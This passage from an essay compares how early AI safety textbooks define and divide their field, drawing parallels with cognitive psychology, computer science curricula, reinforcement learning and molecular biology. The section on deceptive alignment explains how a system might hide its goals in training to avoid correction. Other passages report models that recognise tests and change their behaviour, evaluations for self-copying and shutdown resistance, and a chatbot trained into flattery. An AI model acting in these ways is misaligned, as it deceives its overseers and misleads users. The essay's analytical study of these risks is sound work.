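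This process should catch errors and one-sided claims, but it doesn't mean that all of the more than 100 contributors support every sentence. According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual who worked on it, including the chair. The 2026 edition is also narrower than the first. Bengio and colleagues focused on risks from the most advanced systems and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly because a United Nations panel was to cover broader concerns. Contributors can agree more easily when the report leaves out many of the questions that divide safety researchers from ethics researchers.

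*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came closer to asking researchers directly what they agreed on. A committee of eight, including Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, prepared a draft from the International AI Safety Report and more than a dozen existing lists of research priorities. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed it at a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025. They included academics, officials from government safety institutes, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The organisers then revised the text over several rounds of comments to bring out "points of broad consensus".

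A second conference in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The organisers followed much the same procedure and reported a "high level of expert agreement on research priorities". Neither edition records a vote. Participants could object to a passage and ask for changes, but a reader can't tell how many people would have preferred a different list. People who thought the project misguided were also less likely to attend.

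These documents aren't independent of the textbooks either. The committee for the 2025 edition drew on earlier work by both Ji and Hendrycks, and cited Hendrycks's textbook when discussing how an organisation's procedures and incentives affect safety. Hendrycks also contributed to both editions. His book and the 2025 Singapore Consensus may name the same problems partly because some of the same people helped write them.

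### A shared list of problems

Even so, there was clearly a list of topics for a textbook to record. The 2025 Singapore Consensus sorts technical research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. The Atlas's chapters on evaluations, specification, scalable oversight and interpretability cover topics that also appear in the Consensus. The Atlas departs slightly from what researchers were willing to call part of the field by omitting agent foundations, which the Consensus includes.

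The list changed somewhat within a year. In the 2026 edition, the organisers moved societal resilience from a subsection to a fourth main area, because growing misuse had convinced them that prevention efforts weren't enough. They also gave more attention to AI agents, which by then were acting on people's computers and accounts. A student who had learned the 2025 list would still have recognised most of the new one.

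People can agree on such a list without agreeing on much else. A researcher who thinks loss of control very unlikely can still support work on how to measure the risk, if only to show that others are exaggerating it. Participants also have little reason to object to an added topic, because nobody has to say how much money it deserves or what it should replace. A textbook author does have to make some of these choices, because every topic takes up pages and weeks of a course.

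Agreement on the list didn't extend to the meaning of its most important word, "alignment". Both editions of the Singapore Consensus warn that definitions of alignment vary and that some are incompatible. Scientists don't know what coherent goals or values, if any, current systems have, so much research uses a working definition of alignment as "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". The Consensus includes a glossary, but says its definitions describe how the document uses the terms, "not how they should be used in general". A textbook that did the same would record the state of the field accurately, though students might find it unsatisfying.

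### Likelihood and solutions

Experts disagree most about how likely the worst outcomes are. The first International AI Safety Report, which the 2025 Singapore Consensus quotes on this point, described a broad consensus that AI systems could not yet escape human control, but widely varying opinions about the next several years. Some experts considered loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a "modest-likelihood risk that warrants attention due to its high potential severity". The committee in Singapore treated this disagreement as a reason to develop better ways of assessing the risk and didn't try to settle it.

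By July 2026 there was considerably more evidence. Researchers had tested models for abilities that could contribute to a loss of control, such as copying themselves or resisting shutdown, and some models had shown that they could recognise a test and change their behaviour in response. The 2026 Singapore Consensus still considered current systems unable to cause a full loss of control, and described assessing the risk as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". It clearly expressed more concern than a year earlier, since it also reported credible fears that some AI systems might soon spread through computer networks like an invasive species.

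In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78% agreed or strongly agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". Yet the respondents fell into two groups that disagreed about how important AI safety is. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that they can't. A respondent could agree that researchers should be concerned about a risk without thinking it probable. Field also found that many experts didn't know specific AI safety concepts. A textbook could therefore have taught even some professionals terms that safety specialists took for granted.

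Researchers also disagreed about solutions, but they knew a good deal about one another's opinions. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that alignment researchers generally did not believe that current work was on track to solve alignment, or that existing research agendas covered the plausible approaches well. But they accurately predicted how promising the research community as a whole would consider various technical directions. A well-connected textbook author could therefore have given students a fair account of which approaches other researchers favoured, even without knowing which would work.

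Researchers don't even agree that alignment can be solved. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has warned about advanced AI for many years, wants all AI development to stop until researchers have solved it. Großmann replies that this treats alignment as something to finish once and for all, when people's values change and AI systems may help to change them. He thinks researchers can solve narrow, well-specified problems under restricted conditions, but can't guarantee alignment in general. He still considers technical work on alignment worthwhile, as one of several ways to control risk. An author who presents a research agenda as a step towards solving alignment takes a side in this dispute, perhaps without noticing.

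### Deceptive alignment in the three books

Deceptive alignment is a good test of how the textbook authors handled these disagreements. It is the hypothesis that a system could behave well in training in order to pursue other goals later. The argument is that if a system has goals its developers didn't intend, and is clever enough to expect that people would correct it once they noticed, it has a reason to hide those goals until they can no longer interfere. Its developers could then infer very little from its good behaviour in training about what it would do afterwards.

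How serious a deceptive AI system sounds depends on what a reader wants alignment to achieve. If the goal is for systems to do their tasks reliably, and developers judge this by behaviour they can measure, a deceptive system would pass as aligned for as long as the deception lasted. For researchers who want to avoid a takeover, the same system is close to the worst case. Most concerns about social harm don't depend on whether such a system could exist.

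Hendrycks discusses deceptive alignment under a heading that begins "Tail Risk". A tail risk is an unlikely event with extremely bad consequences, so the heading implies that deceptive alignment is not the normal result of training. This hedge isn't neutral, because it closely matches the middle opinion about loss of control in the first International AI Safety Report, that the risk has a modest likelihood but deserves attention because it could be so severe. An expert who thought loss of control likely would probably find "tail" too reassuring, and one who thought it implausible might leave the topic out of an introductory book.

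The Atlas makes deceptive alignment a main theme of its chapter on generalization. Grey and Segerie present it as part of the broader question of why a trained system might pursue a goal nobody intended. That "might" is a hedge too, but students also judge a topic's importance by how much time they spend on it. Students who finish the chapter will probably conclude that deceptive alignment is one of the field's central problems, as researchers concerned with takeover avoidance believe. Many of these students hope to become researchers, so the emphasis could influence what some of them work on.

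LaCroix hedges by putting superintelligence in an appendix, which is easy to defend in a course on the ethics of computing. But lecturers who run short of time usually drop an appendix before a chapter, so some students could finish the course without learning why other researchers consider deception by a very capable system the hardest part of alignment.

Specialists might not have agreed on a single answer for the textbooks to record. In a 2026 poll, CaML's *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?*, 84% of the respondents on an online forum agreed that deceptive AIs will evade tools for inspecting a model's internal workings. A panel of 14 researchers was much more divided, averaging only 0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5. The panel is weak evidence about the field because most of its members specialise in the risk that AI could cause suffering on an enormous scale, but their comments are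 more useful than their average score. One thought that deceptive AIs would evade inspection only if developers applied strong pressure in training or gave a system a great deal of influence over how its successors were trained, while another expected a continuing contest between deception and detection. Students would learn more from reading about such conditions than from a heading or a chapter's length.

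This background helps explain Boaz Barak's endorsement of Hendrycks's book, which allows for disagreement. He treats the book as an argument for taking catastrophic risks seriously, and an argument can be worth teaching before everyone accepts it. Readers in 2024 would probably have had few objections to the problems Hendrycks chose to study, but they had more reason to disagree with him about how likely the worst of those problems were.

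## Drawing the boundary of the field

Students learn a field's boundaries mostly from what their textbook covers. A topic with its own chapter looks central, one with a page or two looks optional, and beginners may never notice that a topic is missing. Hendrycks, LaCroix and the Atlas had to decide for themselves how much space to give each AI safety problem. In the 1960s, one author made the same decision for psychology by writing a textbook, while a professional society in computer science assigned it to a committee.

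### Neisser and cognitive psychology

For much of the early twentieth century, most experimental psychologists in the United States were behaviourists. They studied observable stimuli and responses, and distrusted explanations that relied on memory, attention or meaning, which nobody could see. Baars, in *The Cognitive Revolution in Psychology*, a history written in the 1980s, dates the crucial change to between 1955 and 1965. Psychologists working separately on memory, language, imagery and attention got reliable results that they could hardly explain without assuming something unobservable in the mind. They cautiously wrote of "selective attention" when they might have written "consciousness". According to Baars, nobody announced a revolution until long afterwards, and many participants broke the behaviourist rules reluctantly.

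By the mid-1960s there were plenty of experiments on cognition, but no textbook treated them as one subject until *Cognitive Psychology* (1967), by the American psychologist Ulric Neisser. He arranged the book in the order in which he thought the mind handles information, starting with its arrival at the sense organs, following it through several transformations, and finishing with its use in memory and thought.

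Neisser defined cognition so broadly that every psychological phenomenon counts as cognitive. His definition, as quoted in the wiki entry *Literature/1967/Neisser*, covers all the processes that transform, store, recover and use sensory input. He distinguished cognitive psychology only by its point of view. He called other viewpoints "equally legitimate and necessary", and gave the example of dynamic psychology, which starts from people's motives.

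His chapters were much narrower than his definition. By the publisher's page counts, Neisser gave 149 of 287 pages to visual cognition and 99 to auditory cognition, together 86% of the book. The part on "higher mental processes" has 28 pages, or 10%. These figures somewhat exaggerate the imbalance, because the parts on seeing and hearing include chapters on visual memory, verbal memory and sentences. Still, a student could reasonably have concluded that cognitive psychologists study how people take in information much more than how they reason.

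Neisser's book was an immediate success. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Remembering the Father of Cognitive Psychology*, his former student Ira Hyman recalls that researchers working on many different problems saw in it a theory that connected their work. Alan Baddeley, a British memory researcher, writes that it "named the field". These are tributes from friends and colleagues, so they probably credit Neisser generously, and they include no figures on courses or citations. But Baars, who wasn't writing a tribute, also singled out the book among the textbooks he recommended for more detail.

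Thomas Verner Moore, an American priest and psychiatrist, had used the name almost thirty years before Neisser, for his 636-page *Cognitive psychology* (Moore, 1939). Few psychologists noticed the book. eCampusOntario's *Cognitive Psychology*, a chapter in an online history of the discipline, attributes this to two very influential books that came out at about the same time, and to Moore's emphasis on consciousness and the active role of the person in an experiment when most psychologists were moving the other way. The chapter also cites a 1997 reassessment by Surprenant and Neath, who thought that in some respects Moore had anticipated modern cognitive psychology better than Neisser did. For example, he included the biology of perception and used cases of brain damage to work out how healthy minds function.

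The comparison is imperfect because Moore's book also contained much that was wrong. But it suggests that a name and a long book aren't enough to establish a field. Neisser could draw on a decade of experiments by people who already worked in roughly the way he described. He recorded their results, and his own contribution was mainly to group their work together.

Neisser could not easily change the boundary afterwards. He became disenchanted with laboratory studies of reaction times and with theories that treated the mind as an information processor, and *Cognition and Reality* (1976) presented an alternative. James Cutting, a colleague at Cornell, remembers that the book was generally received negatively. Hyman credits Neisser's later campaign for research on everyday memory with opening the field to more questions, but Neisser had to argue for the change like anyone else, because by then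 many other psychologists were working within the boundary he had drawn in 1967.

### Curriculum 68 and computer science

Universities began to set up computer science programmes before anyone had settled what to teach. Gupta (2007), in *Computer Science Curriculum Developments in the 1960s*, describes a series of conferences on what the new discipline should include and whether universities should offer it. A curriculum committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, published a preliminary plan in 1965 and the full version, *Curriculum 68*, in 1968 (reprinted in ACM, 1983). The committee cited a survey that had found 12 doctoral programmes in computer science in 1964–65 and projected 38 by 1968–69. Other universities taught similar material under names such as "information science" and "data processing".

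*Curriculum 68* was a set of course outlines and reading lists, and the committee complained that the new area had few textbooks. But its twelve members had to make the same decisions about coverage as a textbook author. They sorted computer science into three divisions:

- Information structures and processes, such as data structures, programming languages and theoretical models of computation.
- Information processing systems, from the design of hardware to operating systems.
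- Methodologies, a list of ten areas of application that included numerical mathematics, graphics and artificial intelligence.

They also listed neighbouring subjects that students would need, such as linear algebra and circuit analysis, without claiming them for computer science.

The committee had proposed sixteen courses in 1965. It kept eleven of them in some form, split two more into two courses each, and added seven new ones, for a total of twenty-two. It dropped the other three because they belonged "more properly to other disciplines". It also left out the social, economic and educational effects of computing. It considered these effects important but not mainly the responsibility of computer scientists, and hoped that departments such as philosophy and sociology would help teach them. Hendrycks gave a similar reason for leaving out many present harms of AI.

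Hemmendinger's *The ACM and IEEE-CS Guidelines for Undergraduate CS Education* quotes a complaint in the trade magazine *Datamation* that the plan's "freezing out the business administration student" seemed somewhat arbitrary. The plan was heavily mathematical, probably because many computer science programmes had started in mathematics or engineering departments. Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, chose the topic of his 1968 Turing lecture, *One Man's View of Computer Science*, because people in the field were still arguing endlessly about what computer science was. In the same passage, he called *Curriculum 68* excellent.

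Many departments taught something close to the committee's plan. In 1971 Gerald Engel surveyed 26 institutions that awarded doctorates in computer or information science. Hemmendinger reports that between 22 and 25 of them offered each of the eight required courses, or something similar, sometimes in another department. Undergraduate programmes matched the plan less closely. Only 14 of the institutions had one, and although all 14 taught the first course, only seven to nine taught most of the other required ones.

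This is better evidence than anyone has for Neisser, but it doesn't show how many of the courses would have existed anyway. Teachers at Michigan and the Carnegie Institute of Technology had already published descriptions of their introductory courses, which were built around algorithms, as the committee's would be. Hemmendinger still concludes that *Curriculum 68* significantly influenced early programmes, but is less sure about its 1978 successor, which may have reflected existing courses as much as it changed them.

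For *ACM Curriculum Reports*, Dziallas and Fincher interviewed people who had worked on these documents over the decades. One contributor to a later curriculum ranked the two the other way round and thought the 1978 version had the most impact, because there wasn't much computer science to influence in 1968. Both opinions could be right, since a committee that publishes early can affect what the first departments teach, while a later one reaches far more departments but finds them harder to change.

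The boundary moved within ten years. The 1978 committee emphasized programming more, made file processing a required course, and recommended a course on computers and society, which its predecessors had left to other departments. It also moved discrete mathematics, which includes logic and the theory of networks, out of the computer science core. Another committee returned it to the core in 2001.

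Dziallas and Fincher describe the early curricula as a weapon that heads of department could use to argue for money, or to explain to a sceptical university why computing was not just a branch of mathematics. A boundary endorsed by a committee is useful for this even if some of its details are arbitrary. Textbooks don't usually have that backing, but a very popular one may not need it. A contributor to the 2013 curriculum observed that a huge number of institutions taught artificial intelligence from the same textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Where courses varied more, the contributors had no standard textbooks to "reverse engineer" and had to work more from scratch.

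### How Hendrycks divided his pages

Researchers wrote the first AI safety textbooks without an equivalent of *Curriculum 68*. The closest document is probably the Singapore Consensus, which appeared after Hendrycks's book and sets priorities for research, not courses. Hendrycks was therefore fairly free to choose what to include. His book has eight chapters and, adding up the publisher's page counts, 488 pages.

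| Chapter | Pages | Share of the main text |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks | 48 | 9.8% |
| 2. Artificial Intelligence Fundamentals | 64 | 13.1% |
| 3. Single-Agent Safety | 61 | 12.5% |
| 4. Safety Engineering | 62 | 12.7% |
| 5. Complex Systems | 41 | 8.4% |
| 6. Beneficial AI and Machine Ethics | 79 | 16.2% |
| 7. Collective Action Problems | 84 | 17.2% |
| 8. Governance | 49 | 10.0% |

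Hendrycks's "Alignment" section, in the third chapter, is 19 pages long (pages 150 to 168), or about 4% of the main text. The chapter on collective action problems, situations where individually sensible choices lead to a bad result for everyone, is more than four times as long. It includes 15 pages on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same parties face the dilemma repeatedly.

Counting by headings understates Hendrycks's coverage of alignment, because he discusses some of what other authors would call alignment under other headings. His first chapter has 11 pages on "rogue AIs", and his third has 14 on goals that emerge in training and on systems that exploit flaws in how people measure success. Including these brings the total to 44 pages, or 9%, which is still only about half the space he gives to collective action.

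The four chapters that draw most on other disciplines cover safety engineering, complex systems, machine ethics and collective action, and make up 55% of the main text. Their share of the book implies that a student of AI safety needs to know some economics and moral philosophy as well as machine learning, an impression few people could have got from a typical machine learning course.

However, page counts aren't a direct measure of importance. Game theory has decades of worked examples that an author can explain at length, whereas there may have been less settled knowledge about alignment to put in an introductory book. Hendrycks also needed 64 pages to explain how AI works because he assumed no background, which doesn't mean he considers it a bigger part of AI safety than governance.

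### Seven topics in three books

The Atlas, by Grey and colleagues, has a very different balance, with four of its nine chapters on specification, generalization, scalable oversight and interpretability. These chapters are mainly about getting an individual AI system to do what people want or checking whether it does. LaCroix gives "AI Safety" one chapter out of twelve. The table shows where each book covers seven topics, judging by its contents and chapter summaries. A topic without its own chapter may still come up in passing.

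| Topic | Hendrycks | Atlas | LaCroix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 11 pages | No chapter | Part of the main argument, but no chapter of its own |
| Interpretability | About 9 pages, under "transparency" | One chapter | Part of the main argument, under "opacity" |
| Governance | One chapter | One chapter | No chapter |
| Game theory | 34 pages | No chapter | No chapter |
| Machine ethics | One chapter | No chapter | One chapter |
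| Evaluations | One page, shared with anomaly detection | One chapter | No chapter, though one on measuring degrees of alignment |
| Superintelligence | No section of its own | A definition in the first chapter | An appendix |

None of the seven topics has its own chapter in all three books. This makes the books look more different than they are, because the table leaves out topics on which they obviously agree. All three explain modern AI before discussing what to do about it, and all consider how a system's objective can differ from what people want. But this shared core is small, and some of it is ordinary machine learning covered in many other textbooks.

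Hendrycks's book and the Atlas resemble each other more than either resembles LaCroix's. Both cover deliberate misuse, competition between developers, deception and power-seeking. Their governance chapters are especially similar, since both go through companies, national governments and international agreements, and both discuss controlling the computing power that AI developers need. Grey and Segerie, who wrote the Atlas, knew Hendrycks's book, so some of the similarity could have come from reading it. The overlap is therefore weaker evidence that the books record a shared view of the subject than it would be if they had been written independently.

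The two textbooks differ most clearly on evaluations. Hendrycks gives them a single page, perhaps partly because he finished his book in 2024. The Atlas has a whole chapter on them, which its authors described in early 2025 as the newest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts "System Evaluations" first in its section on risk assessment, so the Atlas is closer here to what a large group of researchers later agreed to call a priority.

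LaCroix disagrees with the other authors about whether alignment is part of AI safety or the reverse. Hendrycks treats alignment as a small part of AI safety, giving it one section of a chapter on making individual AI systems safe, in a book of eight chapters. LaCroix treats AI safety as one of two approaches to alignment, placing it beside "Machine Ethics" in a part called "Approaches to Value Alignment". Hendrycks and LaCroix can't both be describing a boundary that researchers already shared. The difference follows partly from LaCroix's broader definition of alignment, but students would pick it up from the table of contents even if they never memorised that definition.

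The two books may cover different topics because their authors were writing for different readers, which fits Grey and Segerie's description of the books as complementary. Future researchers have more use for a whole chapter on interpretability than people who may never train a model. Authors in settled fields make similar choices. A physics textbook for medical students leaves out most of physics, but this isn't evidence that physicists disagree about what physics is.

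The reply works fairly well for Hendrycks and the Atlas, and the plans that Grey and Segerie posted on Manifund support it. They offered to add a chapter on cooperative AI, which deals with how AI systems and people can work together, if donors gave €94,000 for a year's work. They also listed systems theory and multi-agent alignment as possible later chapters. Hendrycks had covered closely related subjects at length. Grey and Segerie apparently regarded these topics as part of AI safety and had left them out for lack of time and money, so the two books differ mostly in emphasis.

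Audience explains LaCroix's choices less well. He wrote for an interdisciplinary audience, which helps explain why he gives so much space to philosophical questions about values and language. But his likely readers overlap with those of Hendrycks, whose publisher recommends the book for courses on AI ethics as well as AI safety. Both authors expect some readers to have little mathematics, and both give machine ethics a full chapter. If the two books differed only in audience, LaCroix might have cut the technical detail and kept governance, which needs hardly any mathematics and matters to most students of ethics. Instead, his book has no chapter on governance and treats fairness as part of the central problem, while Hendrycks gives fairness 2% of his book.

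## Fixing definitions and categories

Hendrycks teaches that alignment is part of AI safety, while LaCroix teaches that AI safety is part of alignment, so students who learn from one will have trouble talking to students who learn from the other. A textbook author can also prevent this sort of confusion by restating the work of several groups in one vocabulary. Each group can then use the others' findings, and everyone can see which disagreements were only about words.

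Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto gave reinforcement learning a shared framework in 1998 with mathematical notation. James Watson had done something similar for molecular biology in 1965 with a few memorable principles. The AI safety textbooks by Hendrycks and LaCroix, and the *Atlas*, rely mostly on definitions and categories instead.

### One equation for three kinds of research

In reinforcement learning, nobody tells the learner what to do. It tries different actions and finds out which of them bring the most reward. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, trace the subject to three lines of research that were largely separate for decades:

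- Psychologists studied how animals learn by trial and error. In 1911 Edward Thorndike proposed that an animal becomes more likely to repeat whatever it did just before something satisfying happened.
- Control theorists studied how to run a machine or process well over time. In the 1950s Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, which finds the best action in every situation but usually requires complete knowledge of how the system behaves.
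- A few computer scientists wrote programs that learned by comparing successive predictions. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 could improve its judgment of a position in this way.

Sutton and Barto describe all of this work with a handful of terms. A state is the situation the learner is in, an action is something it can do there, and a reward is a number it receives afterwards. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value of a state is the total reward the learner can expect from then on, with later rewards usually counting for less. In one of their examples, a robot collects empty cans. Its two states are high and low battery charge, and it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or recharge. It receives a reward for each can and a penalty if its battery dies and somebody has to rescue it.

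The different lines of research meet in an equation that Bellman worked out for the value of a state. Here it is in a slightly condensed form, with the symbols of the second edition, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018):

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma\, v_\pi(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s\right]$$

- $\pi$ is the learner's policy.
- $s$ is a particular state, and $v_\pi(s)$ is its value to a learner that follows the policy $\pi$.
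- $t$ is the present time step, and $S_t$ is the state the learner is in at that time. The vertical bar means "given that", so the last part of the equation means "given that the learner is now in state $s$".
- $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that arrives at the next step, and $S_{t+1}$ is the state that comes with it.
- $\gamma$ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. A low $\gamma$ makes distant rewards count for little.
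- $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over everything that might happen next, weighted by how likely it is under the policy.

The value of a state is the reward the learner expects next plus the expected value of the next state, discounted. Suppose a learner moves at random around a five-by-five grid, with a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9. The central square has a value of 0.7, and the four squares next to it have values of 2.3, 0.7, 0.4 and −0.4, which average 0.75. A step from the centre earns no reward, so the central square's value is 0.9 times 0.75, or about 0.7.

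A control theorist who knows how a system behaves can write one such equation for each state and solve them together. A program without that knowledge can learn from experience, using temporal-difference learning. After each step, it adds the reward it just received to the discounted value of its new state, and moves its estimate for the old state a little towards the total.

Psychologists already had a closely related rule. In the Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972, an animal that hears a bell before it gets food learns from the difference between the outcome it predicted and the outcome that followed. Starkweather and Uchida point out that temporal-difference learning relies on the same kind of difference. The two rules make the same comparison if there is only one signal to learn about and $\gamma$ is zero, so that only the next reward counts. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive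 Science's *Reinforcement Learning*, psychologists and applied mathematicians had worked on these problems in parallel, and some of their methods shared important features. The common notation made this existing resemblance easy to see.

Most of the agreement was older than the textbook. Sutton and Barto write that the different lines of research came together in the late 1980s, and that Chris Watkins completed the union in 1989 with Q-learning, a method for learning how good each action is in each state. By 1998, Bellman's equation was about forty years old and the field had hundreds of active researchers. Sutton and Barto had done a good part of the research themselves.

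Sutton and Barto added a clear exposition that assumed only elementary probability, and they also changed what the field included. They defined reinforcement learning by its problems, so any effective way of solving those problems belonged to it. This brought in dynamic programming, even though it usually involves no learning from experience, and they admitted that the result felt "a little unnatural". They firmly excluded supervised learning, in which a teacher supplies the right answers, and thought many earlier researchers had confused it with reinforcement learning. They also argued that a learner needs to estimate values to search efficiently for a good policy. This left little room for evolutionary methods, which try out whole policies and keep the best.

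The 1998 book combined disciplines less fully than its history chapter might suggest. Sutton and Barto wrote almost entirely from the viewpoint of AI and engineering, and did not add full chapters on psychology and neuroscience until twenty years later.

Not everyone adopted Sutton and Barto's terms. Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis had called much the same subject "neuro-dynamic programming" in a 1996 book, which Sutton and Barto recommended to mathematical readers. *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning* (Barto and Dietterich, 2004) still used the term "approximate dynamic programming". The extra names probably did little harm, because anyone who knows the mathematics can translate between them. Sutton and Barto even changed many of their own symbols for the second edition, without altering the mathematics, because they had found in their teaching that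 the old ones confused people.

### Watson's principles

Biologists had no equation like Bellman's to organise their knowledge of the gene. James Watson, who had worked out the structure of DNA with Francis Crick in 1953, based his textbook on ten lectures for beginners at Harvard. According to *James D. Watson (1928–2025)* (Witkowski and Stillman, 2026), no undergraduate textbook covered molecular genetics when Watson started lecturing there.

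In the preface to *Molecular Biology of the Gene*, Watson (1965) said he expected some readers to complain that he had stated his arguments too strongly for such a fast-moving subject. He replied that a particular fact might turn out to rest on bad evidence, but almost all the basic concepts were sound. "This was not true five years ago", he added, and a book for beginners would have been unwise then.

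Watson was not a neutral judge, since his own laboratory had helped to establish some of those concepts. One was the existence of messenger RNA, the molecule that carries instructions from DNA to the parts of the cell that make protein. But a team that included Sydney Brenner and François Jacob demonstrated it at the same time, and their result is better evidence than Watson's confidence that the concept was sound.

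Watson's own contribution was the arrangement. When he had to choose between a principle and experimental details, he preferred to keep the principle. His subheadings were statements, where most authors would have used topics. *Girls, guts, gossip and genetic glory* (Turney, 2005) describes short sections that build a single argument. The illustrator, Keith Roberts, was 18, and his ways of drawing molecules became conventional. The book had sold 100,000 copies by 1970.

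In a cell, DNA is the template for RNA, and RNA carries the instructions for making protein. Watson's textbook summarised this as "DNA → RNA → protein" and called it the central dogma, a phrase Watson took from Crick. This simple statement caused a misunderstanding that has lasted for sixty years, because Crick had meant something narrower. Matthew Cobb (2017), in *60 years ago, Francis Crick changed the logic of biology*, quotes Crick's notes from 1956: "Once information has got into a protein it can’t get out again." This rules out a route from protein back to RNA or DNA, but not one from RNA back to DNA.

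In 1970 Howard Temin and others reported a tumour virus that takes that route. In *Central Dogma of Molecular Biology*, Crick (1970) replied to an unsigned article headed "Central dogma reversed" by restating what he had meant. The virus was an exception to Watson's version of the dogma but not to Crick's. Cobb calls Watson's version "profoundly misleading" in Asimov Press' *Francis Crick Was Misunderstood*. Many people still believe it because textbooks teach it, according to a 2025 paper, *Generalizing the central dogma as a cross-hierarchical principle of biology*.

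Watson's summary was accurate for most of what happens in most cells, and it was probably easier to remember than Crick's. But students learned one author's paraphrase as a law of biology, much as Fleck had described. Some of them might have misread Crick's version too, though few beginners would have read it.

### Three schemes for AI safety

Hendrycks has two schemes. In his first chapter he sorts catastrophic risks by their source:

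- Malicious use: someone uses AI to cause harm on purpose.
- AI race: competition leads companies or countries to deploy unsafe systems, although this is in nobody's interest.
- Organizational risks: accidents happen because AI systems, and the organisations that build them, are complicated.
- Rogue AIs: people fail to control systems that are more intelligent than they are.

He describes the causes of these risks as intentional, structural, accidental and internal, in that order.

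In his third chapter, Hendrycks divides technical safety into monitoring, robustness, alignment and systemic safety. Monitoring includes looking inside a model and watching for unexpected abilities. Robustness means that a system stays reliable when someone attacks it or when its measure of success is flawed. Alignment covers deception, power-seeking and techniques for controlling AI systems. Systemic safety is about a system's surroundings and includes using AI to improve cyber defence.

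Both schemes come from papers that Hendrycks co-wrote. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), written with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, sets out the four sources of risk, and the textbook's first chapter has almost the same title. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), written with Nicholas Carlini of Google, John Schulman of OpenAI and Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley, sets out the four parts of technical safety. Using categories from Hendrycks's own papers moves the book towards the creating end of the scale. Still, other researchers had up to three years to adopt or criticise these categories before the textbook appeared, and the division of technical safety came from people at several organisations.

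In the *Atlas*, Grey and colleagues sort risks into three categories. Misuse means that people use AI for harm, misalignment means that AI systems fail in unintended ways, and systemic risks arise when AI interacts with other complex systems, such as an economy. They sort strategies the same way, so a student who has learned the risks already knows where to place remedies such as monitored access to a model for misuse, technical research for misalignment, and governance for systemic risks. The International AI Safety Report divides risks very similarly, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. This suggests that Grey and colleagues were recording a classification that many specialists found acceptable.

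The two books classify competition between developers differently. Hendrycks counts it as one of four sources of risk, while Grey and colleagues say it worsens all three of their kinds of risk. Evidence is unlikely to decide between these treatments, since both describe the same pressure on the same companies.

LaCroix's scheme is his definition of value alignment as a problem of delegation, in which a person is the principal and an AI system is the agent. As Nyrup reconstructs it, things can go wrong along three axes:

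- Objectives: the system pursues a poor substitute for what the principal really wants.
- Information: the principal doesn't know something important about the system, such as what it can do or what data it learned from.
- Principals: several people have a stake in the system, and they want different things or know different amounts about it.

LaCroix defines the conditions under which the alignment problem can arise, but not what it would mean for a system to be aligned. He sees this as an advantage, because nobody has to decide whether a machine really has goals, or which values count as human ones. Among the familiar topics of AI ethics, he puts bias under objectives, transparency under information, and privacy, sustainability and accountability under principals.

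Some words have different meanings in different schemes. Hendrycks uses "systemic safety" for a kind of research, while the *Atlas* uses "systemic risks" for a kind of harm. Researchers already attach three ideals to the word "alignment", and the textbooks also differ on how much it covers.

### Sorting a flattering chatbot

Suppose a company trains a chatbot to give answers that users rate highly. People tend to rate answers higher when they praise or agree with them, so training makes flattery more common. Eventually the chatbot tells someone that a hopeless business plan is brilliant. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become too flattering.

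| Scheme | Where the chatbot belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks, sources of risk | Rogue AIs | This is where he introduces proxy gaming, in which a system exploits a flawed measure of success |
| Hendrycks, technical safety | Robustness | He puts his main discussion of proxy gaming here, and not under alignment |
| *Atlas* | Misalignment | The system fails in an unintended way, which the chapter on specification covers as "reward hacking" |
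| LaCroix | Mainly objectives, but also information and principals | Approval is a poor substitute for good advice, users can't see why the chatbot praises them, and the company may want something different from its users |

Hendrycks, Grey and LaCroix would all agree that the company wanted helpful answers, measured approval because it was easier to measure, and got a system that was good at winning approval. They would disagree about whether to call this an alignment problem. It is one by the definitions in the *Atlas* and LaCroix's book, but might not be by the definition in Hendrycks's third chapter.

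"Rogue" is an odd word for a flattering chatbot that does exactly what its training rewarded. But Hendrycks explains that he uses small examples of each risk to discuss how it might grow into a catastrophe, so the heading describes what proxy gaming could lead to more than how the chatbot behaves now.

The classification also depends on details unrelated to the chatbot. If managers knew about the flattery but released the model to keep up with a competitor, Hendrycks could put the case under the AI race. If the company's testers had raised a warning that nobody passed on, it would be an organizational risk. Grey and colleagues would probably still call it misalignment, made worse by competition. They would probably also call it a systemic risk if so many people relied on flattering chatbots that it changed how they argued with one another. Accidents usually have several causes, and Hendrycks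 warns that many of the risks he discusses cut across his categories.

LaCroix's axes work better here because a case can have something wrong on all of them at once. The question of whose objectives count is also more prominent than in the other schemes. If the company is the principal and mainly wants people to keep coming back, the flattering chatbot may serve that goal very well.

### How far a definition can stretch

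Flattery is a favourable case for LaCroix. Nyrup fully accepts the objectives axis because it replaces loose talk about values with a definite kind of problem that both present and future systems can have, but he has doubts about the rest.

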